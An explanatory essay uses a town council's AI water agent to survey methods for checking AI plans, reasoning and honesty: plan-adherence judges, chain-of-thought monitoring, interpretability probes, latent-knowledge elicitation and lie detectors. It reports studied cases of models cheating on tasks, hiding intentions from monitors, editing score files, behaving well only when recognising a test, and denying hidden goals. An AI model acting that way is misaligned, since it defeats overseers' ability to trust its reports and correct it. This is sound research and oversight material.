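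On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80.1%. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could identify the order of the ladders. The measure is strict, since one small dip in seven steps fails a sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. But the half-space test also depends on individual comparisons, so such dips could change its result.

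Ajavi and colleagues found that reasoning improved coherence more than model size did. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 improved from 25.3% to 58.2% with reasoning, while the full-sized version without it scored 41.3%. They did not find that larger models were consistently more coherent. Consistency was also lower for religion and personal freedom than for saving lives and species. The council could use the same idea to check its own test. If the agent chooses 60 litres over the cut in bills, the council should ask again with 70.

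Assuming a linear reward is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be as complicated as the tester likes. "All three limits held this year" could be one. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is the combination of linearity and shared features, and sharing is the harder part. Suppose an agent with weights of (3, 2) also gives a weight of 5 to a feature the council has never thought of, such as receiving few complaints from the town centre. If shutting off the hillside scores 1 on that feature and opening the valves scores 0, the agent values *b* at 7 and *a* at 3. It would pass a test that covered only the two known weights, and then shut off the hillside. Brown and colleagues point to methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person tells it, and ask for new ones, but in this example the council is the one missing a feature.

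Even when the features are known, language models report their weights only roughly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, each with random weights on five features, such as the ceiling height of a flat. The weights did not appear in this training data. When the researchers asked for them, the models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best explained their choices. After training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not in those examples. The reports reflect self-knowledge, since the same models scored close to zero without the first round of training. But at a correlation of 0.75, the reports explain only about 56% of the variation in the weights, which is too imprecise for close decisions. The researchers told the models which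 five features to report on and discarded answers that left any out or invented others.

The test also assumes that the agent answers truthfully, but an agent that recognizes the test may say what the examiner wants to hear. Even sincere answers may have little to do with how an agent does its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, which predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for an outcome the model liked in 51.2% of cases, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time. The experiment measured the quality of writing, not decisions, so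 it does not show that the water agent would ignore its stated preferences when it sets the valves. But it does mean that the council needs separate evidence that the agent acts on its answers.

Another problem is that a language model used to write the test may give inconsistent estimates. The council might give a model the residents' comments and ask how much they would pay for various improvements. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described people's tastes to six models and asked either what a person would pay for one item or what price change would make two offers equally attractive. For each model, no single set of values could explain all the answers, even though the researchers let every item have its own value and did not assume a linear reward. The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments,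 and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. An agent could therefore pass or fail the test because of how someone worded the questions to the model, so the council should check the model's estimates with real residents.

### Testing without a single reward function

Some recent work drops the requirement that an agent's values, or the people's, form one reward function. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats an agent's values as a hidden hypothesis that determines how it acts in every situation. The hypothesis may be a reward function, a ranking of outcomes or a set of rules. This suits an agent that follows "never cut off the hospital" as a rule without weighing it against bills, but it gives the tester many more possibilities to rule out.

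*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts from a large collection of requirements instead of one true reward, and examines whether a system that meets a random sample of them will also meet others from the collection. The council could gather several thousand requirements from residents and test the agent on 300 drawn at random. If the agent met all 300, the council could use the calculation for a clean record to be 95% confident that the agent would fail no more than about 1% of the collection. The council would have to keep the sample secret from the agent's supplier, who could otherwise train the agent to pass. The result would cover only requirements that somebody had thought to include, and the requirement about the hillside could still be among the 1% that the agent fails.

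## Finding out which plan the agent is following

In May of the fifth year the reservoir is at 38%, and the water agent buys water from the neighbouring utility. Its plan is to buy whenever the reservoir is below 40% at the end of May, so the council's engineer is satisfied. But the agent may have bought because the neighbour's price was low. If so, it might let the reservoir fall in a drought, when the price is high, despite the plan.

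The council can look for the agent's real plan in three places: the plan it presents, the reasoning it writes while working, and the activity inside its network. Each is faithful if it matches what produces the agent's actions. Faithfulness is stricter than plan adherence, which requires only that the actions match the plan. The purchase in May adhered to the plan even if the agent really made it because of the low price.

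| Source | Faithful if | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Presented plan | The agent uses the plan to decide what to do | It skips or adds steps, or acts the same when someone changes the plan |
| Written reasoning | The text contains the steps that lead to the action | Something the text never mentions changes the action |
| Decoded network activity | The network uses the decoded pattern to choose | Altering the pattern leaves the action unchanged |

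### The plan the agent presents

Reading a plan takes much less time than checking the work, so people are tempted to check only the plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found software developers doing this. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers by theme.

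Developers often drew up a plan with the agent before it wrote any code. When they reviewed the finished work, they relied heavily on that plan as "a faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five developers who did this. One looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what the agent did in between. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. That developer then wrote more detailed plans, hoping the agent would follow them blindly.

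Few of the developers watched their agents at work, and most never looked at the written reasoning unless prompted. One estimated that an agent was confidently wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time. The study is small, and the researchers and 12 of the developers worked for Microsoft. It covers what developers assume about plans, but not how often agents follow them.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Goal-Plan-Action (GPA), a framework that scores an agent's plan separately from how well the agent followed it. Plan quality is high if the plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable steps and picks the right tool for each one. Plan adherence is high if every action corresponds to a step in the plan, or in a revised plan if the agent made one. The two scores can differ, since an agent can follow a useless plan exactly or abandon a good one.

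The main test used 117 records of a research agent answering hard questions. In this system, a manager agent made plans and passed tasks to a search agent. Experts had already marked 570 errors in the records. Jia and colleagues had people label each error with one or more types. For each type, they then instructed a separate judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, to look only for that type of error. They used half of the records to develop the judges and the other half, with 281 errors, to test them.

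| | Plan quality | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test half | 14 | 65 |
| Errors with a high impact | 3 | 52 |
| Share of the errors that the judge caught | 71% | 89% |
| Share of the judge's findings that the experts had also marked | 37% | 52% |
| Agreement with a person's score, on three levels | 70% | 86% |
| Consistency when the judge repeated its work (1 is perfect) | 0.63 | 0.83 |

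The agent departed from its plan more than four times as often as it made a bad one, and the departures usually did more harm. A developer who had checked only the plans would have missed most of these problems. The result comes from one agent design, so the ratio may differ for others.

The adherence judge did better than the quality judge on every measure, probably because it only had to compare two records, while judging quality means imagining better plans. The quality figures are less certain because they come from 14 errors. Both judges raised many apparent false alarms, but Jia and colleagues found that some were real errors the experts had missed. An automatic search for clearer instructions raised the quality judge's consistency from 0.63 to 0.81. The full set of judges caught 95% of the errors, while a single judge checking for every kind of error caught about 55%.

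Two of the three agents in the study showed no explicit plan, so the researchers could not score their plans. The council should make a written plan a condition of using the agent, and require a new version whenever the plan changes. The plan must also be specific, because an agent whose plan is only to "manage demand in dry years" could cut off the hillside districts and still be following it.

Even a perfect adherence score covers only the parts of the plan that the agent has had occasion to follow, and it never had to buy water in the three wet years. The engineer can test whether the agent is using the plan at all by changing it. If the engineer lowers the threshold for buying from 40% to 30% and the agent still buys at 38%, something other than the plan is causing the purchase. This test doesn't show whether people would notice a bad plan when approving it.

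### The reasoning it writes while working

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read it for signs that the agent is pursuing something it should not. For the purchase in May, the agent might write "reservoir at 38%, so the rule applies" or "price is low, good time to buy".

The text may also be a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to explain addition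 from explanations in its training data, but it had learned to add in a different way.

That explanation came after the answer, and the model did not need it to do the sum. Longer tasks are different because a language model can do only a limited number of steps in a row without writing anything down. For each word it writes, information passes once through a fixed number of layers, and every step that depends on an earlier one uses up some of them. Gurnee and colleagues showed this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.5 silently worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 became prominent about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% further on, and 49 only in the final layers.

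The model fitted three steps into one pass, but it probably could not fit thirty. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that a model can get around this limit by thinking out loud, writing down an intermediate result and then reading it back to continue from there. On a task with many dependent steps, a model therefore tends to write its working in the text, where a monitor can see it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it.

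The water agent would need to write a lot to compare ten schedules for replacing the mains. But it could silently decide that complaints from the hillside matter less than complaints from the town centre, then write out pages of accurate arithmetic based on that decision. A long task therefore reveals more about the agent's calculations than about its motives. The language models that chose between trading ships sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the more profitable ship, so even a motive that appears in the text may not be the one that determines the choice.

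Experiments from 2025 are consistent with this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, but cheating on programming tasks takes more. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied such cheating in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

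**Measuring monitorability.** Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. It only has to reveal enough for the monitor to answer a particular question, such as whether the agent cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They gave a monitor the reasoning from runs where they already knew the right answer, and used three kinds of test:

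- they changed something in the task that affected the model's behaviour, and the monitor had to detect the influence;
- the model could solve a problem in several ways, and the monitor had to say which one it used;
- the monitor had to say whether the result had some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

The score is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs that it clears. If a monitor caught 90% of the runs in which the water agent favoured the town centre, and cleared 80% of the others, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would catch all the bad ones but score 0. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning, at the scale they studied, did not reduce monitorability much.

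That reassurance may not hold for newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. A decrease can mean that a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, or that a monitor can learn less from what it writes. Either way, a monitor that worked well on the council's old model could miss more on a new one. The council should ask the supplier for each new model's monitorability score, measured on tasks like running a water supply.

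Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. This stopped some of the cheating, but with enough training the model learned to avoid the penalty by leaving its intention out of the text while continuing to cheat. The monitor then detected less of the cheating. Rewarding short reasoning may have a similar but milder effect, since it leaves less text to monitor.

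Training what a model says can also improve how it behaves. Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" appeared in its internal activity. When the researchers removed those patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. Training a model's words may therefore change how it acts or only how it describes its actions, and no one can tell which from the words alone. If the supplier trains the agent to write reassuring reasoning about fairness, the council can no longer treat that reasoning as independent evidence that the agent is fair.

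The engineer can test whether the written reasoning affects the agent's actions by stopping the agent partway through a simulated decision and editing the text. If the engineer changes "reservoir at 38%" to "reservoir at 60%" in both the reasoning and the readings the agent receives, an agent following its rule should no longer buy. If changing only the price stops the purchase, and the reasoning never mentioned the price, the reasoning was unfaithful.

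### The activity inside its network

Researchers can train probes to decode particular facts from the long lists of numbers that make up a network's activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had learned only from playing, with no built-in world model or planning method.

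The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They chose facts that a plan would have to contain. For each square, one fact was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Another was the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, or "never".
2. They ran the agent through 3,000 puzzles and recorded its activity, which included 32 numbers for each square in each layer. After each puzzle, they labelled every square with what the agent had gone on to do.
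3. They trained a probe to predict the labels from the activity. If *g* is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe computes a score *w_k* · *g* for each possible answer *k*, using a list of weights *w_k*. It picks the answer with the highest score.
4. They tested the probe on 1,000 new puzzles and compared it with a probe that saw only the board.
5. They added *w_k* to the activity at chosen squares, so that *g* became *g* + *w_k*, and watched whether the agent changed its route.

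Step 4 guards against a probe that computes the plan itself instead of reading it from the agent. Probes given the agent's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the information came from the agent. The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, although an arrow was sometimes missing. The agent sometimes dropped an unworkable route and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its decoded plan became more accurate.

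Step 5 is a causal intervention, which is necessary because a network can contain information that it never uses. Bush and colleagues prepared 400 puzzles with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers:

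| What the researchers tried to redirect | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The agent was therefore using the plan that the probe had read. This is stronger evidence than a presented plan or written reasoning usually gives, because the researchers changed the plan inside the agent and its actions changed to match. A comparable experiment on the water agent would put "reservoir below 40%" into its internal activity and check whether it bought water.

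**Planned rhymes.** A language model has many more possible plans than a Sokoban player. Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable copy of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable ideas. They then traced which features affected which others for a given text. The copy is imperfect, so they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

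Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line leading to "habit". They also inserted planned words into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their features missed some of the words. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they try.

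**Words a model could say.** The tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, the Jacobian lens, does not require anyone to choose the facts to look for in advance. It lists the words that a model's current activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity *h_ℓ* affects the activity in the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

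*J_ℓ* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h_ℓ*].

Multiplying the current activity by *J_ℓ*, and then by the weights the model uses to turn its last layer into words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts, not just the next word in this one. To test whether the model is using a word, the researchers measure how strongly that word's pattern and another word's pattern are present, then swap the two amounts without changing anything else.

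The researchers used this tool to repeat the rhyme experiment on a newer model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme.

The same method can be used on steps that never appear in the text. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" as an intermediate step. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

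Anthropic also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers found a case in which the model edited the file of scores instead of improving a system's performance as it was supposed to. The lens showed the word "manipulation" in the model's activity as it typed the false values. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have used blackmail and never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognizing the test. This kind of experiment could help the council judge how far to trust a passed drought simulation.

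A word in the lens may have no effect on what the model is doing, and the model may do something by a route the lens does not show. When a model was reading a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The patterns that the lens picks out make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. They matter most for tasks with several steps, where performance fell to almost nothing when the researchers removed them. The basic lens also covers only ideas that fit a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a short word or part of one, so it might show "hillside" but not "keep the hillside above 50 litres unless the price doubles".

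Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, has independently reproduced some of the findings on an open model. The council could not do the same with most commercial models, so it would need the supplier to run the lens or give an independent laboratory access to the network.

### How far ahead anyone has read a plan

The word "rabbit" came seven words after the line break. In Sokoban, the probes decoded what the agent would do in the rest of the puzzle, but the board had only 64 squares, all visible. In the experiment with the door and the key, the probes recovered only some of the steps the language model was about to take through the grid.

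Finding a plan that lasts for days is far harder, partly because of its length. An agent that writes only ten words a minute produces 14,400 words a day, about 2,000 times the length of the line about the rabbit. Training a probe would also be harder. Researchers trained the Sokoban probes on 3,000 finished puzzles, where they could see what the agent had gone on to do, but nobody has records of 3,000 decades of managing a water supply. Simulated decades could replace them, but the probe might then work only in simulations. The researchers also knew what to look for, since every Sokoban plan consists of moves and pushes. A plan for a water supply can include a phone call to a contractor or a decision to wait for a better forecast.

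A long plan may never exist in full inside the network. A language-model agent often keeps its plan in notes and files, and reads the relevant part before each step. Inspecting its activity in March would not reveal a purchase planned for May if the agent has not yet read that page of its notes. At best, current methods could show what the agent has in mind during a single decision, such as closing a valve. This could still help the engineer, who could choose the few decisions that would do the most harm if the agent had the wrong reason for them, and ask the supplier to examine those. A probe for the agent's next action, however, does not show what results it expects from closing the valve.

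### When the sources disagree

In a simulated drought, the plan is to buy water, and the agent writes in its reasoning that it has compared the costs and chosen the best option. But it reduces the pressure on the hillside. The engineer can tell from the valve settings that the agent has departed from its plan, without looking inside the agent's network. The written reasoning may help explain why. If the agent mentions a price limit that the plan left out, the council can add the limit to the plan or tell the agent to ignore it.

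If the agent's reasoning doesn't explain its choice, the supplier can look for patterns in the network that appear when the agent cuts the pressure but not when it buys water. If one of them is "complaints", the supplier weakens it and runs the same drought again. If the agent now buys water, complaints probably played a part in its choice, although weakening the pattern could also have disrupted something else. If it still cuts the pressure, the supplier keeps searching, and the council keeps the valves under human control in the meantime.

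Agreement between the sources also deserves some suspicion, because the same training shapes all three. A supplier could reward the agent for plans that pass the adherence judge, reasoning that passes the monitor and activity that looks harmless through the lens. Baker and colleagues showed that this kind of training can make written reasoning misleading, and the other checks could become unreliable in the same way. The council can ask the supplier which checks it used in training and have someone else run at least one check the supplier didn't use.

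## Finding out what the agent expects the plan to do

Even if the supplier can show that the agent uses the fact "reservoir below 40%" when it decides to buy water, the council does not know what the agent expects to happen after the purchase. The council needs to find out whether the agent reports its expectations honestly and whether those expectations are right. These are separate questions, because an agent can honestly report a wrong forecast of the rain, or forecast the rain correctly and tell the council something else.

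### Knowledge the council cannot check

The plan connects a new borehole in the sixth year. Suppose the agent has worked out from old surveys and pumping tests that the borehole will slowly draw solvent from a disused factory site into the groundwater. The town's routine tests do not cover this solvent, and nobody has drilled a monitoring well near the factory. The pollution is a latent variable, a fact that the person asking cannot observe directly. The council can ask the agent whether the water will stay clean, but it cannot check the answer.

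*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK. In the paper's example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The owner watches through a camera, and the system searches for actions after which the camera will show the diamond in its place. Some of those actions keep burglars out, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so it has the information the owner needs. The problem is to train it to give that information when the owner asks.

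The obvious method is to train the system on easy cases. People ask about situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, reward correct replies, and hope that the system will treat hard questions in the same way. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that this training could produce:

- A direct translator works out what is happening and puts it into terms people understand.
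- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever the person would be right, so they earn the same rewards in those cases. One reason to expect the direct translator is that the system already has to understand the situation to predict it, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But if the people giving feedback make mistakes, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores higher. Extra cameras would make the owner harder to fool, but a good enough planner might find a way to fool all the cameras.

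### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem precisely enough to prove results about it. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements, so they can reward it for a correct answer about the temperature. Nobody measures sunshine. The reporter may be able to infer it from its effect on the temperature, but the developers have no record to check the reporter's answer against.

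The researchers draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each fact, decision or reward to whatever it affects. In the weather diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements but not to the reward.

Let *Y* be the fact someone asks about, and let *o* be everything the agent has observed. The two definitions are:

- The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*.
- The answer *y* is honest if *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) is at least as high as the probability of any other answer, where *P* comes from the agent's own world model.

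A football referee can make an honest but wrong call because he lacks information or because he has a bad model of the world. He lacks information if he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and they wrongly report a player offside. He has a bad model of the world if his linesmen are always right but he overrules a correct report because he believes someone has bribed them.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, these are the only two obstacles. If an agent's observations are enough to settle the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. One assumption is that an answer affects only the agent's reward. The council's questions don't fit this assumption well, because the answer about the borehole may determine whether anyone drills it.

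### Why correct feedback is not enough

Developers can reward only the answers that their evaluator, the person or system that marks them, judges to be true. So even if a capable agent's honest answers are also the true ones, trying to reward truth may not produce honesty. The agent could instead earn the reward by always giving the answer the evaluator would give. Such an agent is called an evaluation simulator, a more general term for the human simulator.

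Suppose the evaluator uses the simple rule that warm, dry days are sunny. The rule is always right in the region where the reporter trains. In another region, a warm, dry wind often blows under thick cloud, and the reporter can recognize those days from the wind speed.

| Day | Truth | Evaluator's view | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry, calm | Sunny | Sunny | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
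| Training: cold, wet | Cloudy | Cloudy | "Cloudy" | "Cloudy" |
| New region: warm, dry, windy | Cloudy | Sunny | "Cloudy" | "Sunny" |

The proof of the impossibility theorem generalizes this table:

1. Take two goals. One rewards the answer that is most likely to be true given the agent's observations, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator would give.
2. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, both goals reward the same answers there.
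3. Outside training, there is at least one set of conditions in which the evaluator is wrong, so the goals reward different answers.
4. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere does perfectly in training and then answers dishonestly in those conditions.
5. A training strategy that has no preference among agents that do perfectly in training may therefore produce this one.

Training an agent only on feedback about its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. When such training produces a dishonest agent, the failure is a case of goal misgeneralization, as when game-playing agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

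Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes errors in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent with the best possible score is dishonest. If the training region had included cloudy days with a warm, dry wind, the highest-scoring answer on those days would have been "sunny". Random errors are less harmful because an agent cannot learn to exploit them. For the water agent, a laboratory that always misses one chemical is therefore a worse source of feedback than one that occasionally mislabels a bottle.

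### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is. It assumes that the training strategy doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well, whereas real training algorithms may favour one kind of network over another. For instance, if translating what the agent knows takes less computation than simulating a person's beliefs, a method that favours simple solutions could usually produce honest agents. Christiano and colleagues examined ways to make training favour honest agents and found that none of them was sufficient in the worst case, though they remained optimistic about finding others.

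Developers can also reduce the number of conditions in which the evaluator is wrong by turning latent variables into observable ones. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a monitoring well beside the factory would make the solvent observable. But the council has to suspect a problem before it pays for a well, and it cannot drill one for every question.

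The theorem does not cover methods that use the network's internal activity. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, but these methods may have to translate between different ones. The owner of the diamond thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the system might represent what occupies each point in space. That translation is simple enough, but if an agent represents groundwater in terms that correspond to nothing in hydrology, it is hard even to say what an honest answer would be.

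### Detecting lies from inside the network

A lie detector for language models tries to tell whether a model believes what it says. To test one, researchers need models that can be shown to say things they do not believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models. One kind had learned that its user was a woman. When she asked for a French translation of a sentence about herself, it used feminine forms, but when she asked whether it knew her gender, it said it did not. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

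The researchers tested four lie detectors. Two were probes of the network's activity. A third asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each answer and looked for changes in how strongly the model leaned towards "yes". The fourth was another language model that read the written reasoning. On ordinary models instructed to lie, the first three had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. On models trained to lie, their accuracies fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the test was biased in its favour because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

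Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they can contribute to a wider investigation. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has a particular goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach. Even such a claim would not rule out the goal, because a model may have a goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

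Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later got better results on many of the same hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood that the transcript itself exposed, such as a claim that contradicted an earlier tool result. They then tested the probes on eight models that denied having a hidden goal. For five of the models, the probe had a 90.4% to 99.7% chance of ranking a random lie above a random honest denial. The chance was 81% and 83% for the two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 63% for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Further tests suggested that this last model may not have believed it had the goal when the researchers asked.

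A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie, whatever answer it then gave. This method's median score was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) similarly found that asking a model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline.

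One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users, and it denied having this goal to both groups. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the role it plays for free users.

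If a council thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is hiding something, a clean result at the first detection rate lowers that chance to 0.7%, while a clean result at the second rate leaves it at 10%. The supplier should therefore question the agent in the control room, with its usual instructions and tools, as well as in a separate interview.

**What a probe has learned.** Using the network's activity gets around the theorem, but training a probe raises a similar problem, because the labels may fit something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases designed to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that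 had learned to detect obedience would rate the wrong answer as more truthful. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. A new probe, whose training included correct answers that broke the instructions, passed all three. The eight were simpler than the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which may therefore do better.

The hardest case for the council is a question whose answer nobody can label as true or false. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods intended for this situation. Some train a probe on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and apply it to harder ones. Others use no labels and look for a pattern in the network that gives opposite values to a statement and its denial. Truth has this property, but so do other things, such as whether a particular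 person agrees with the statement.

The methods did worse at picking the correct solution to a mathematics problem when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. They also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were correct, and when some questions had no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the figures may not hold for newer models. The result with the agreeing character still matters for the council, because a method that finds what the council believes instead of what is true has found the evaluation simulator again.

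### Calibration and the Brier score

An honest answer is not always enough to judge a plan. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as giving the most probable answer, so an agent that estimates a 45% chance of pollution is honest if it says the borehole will stay clean. The council should instead ask for probabilities, which it can then score against the outcomes it can observe.

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on. For example, the agent might forecast each week the chance that a water main will burst. It gives a 20% chance in ten of the weeks, and a main bursts in two of them. It gives a 70% chance in another ten, and a main bursts in seven, so the agent is calibrated on this small record.

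The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster tells risky weeks from safe ones. It is the average of (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. For the weeks when the agent forecast 20%, its score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16. For the weeks when it forecast 70%, its score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. The average over both groups is 0.185.

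| Forecasts for the same 20 weeks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The agent's 20% and 70% | 0.185 |
| 5% and 95% instead | 0.2275 |
| Always 45%, the overall rate | 0.2475 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this split to evaluate forecasts by AI agents. The first part is the uncertainty of the events, which is 0.2475 here. A forecaster lowers its score by separating likely cases from unlikely ones and raises it by being badly calibrated. The agent's score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 + 0. The overconfident forecaster in the second row separates the weeks equally well, but its poor calibration adds 0.0425 to its score.

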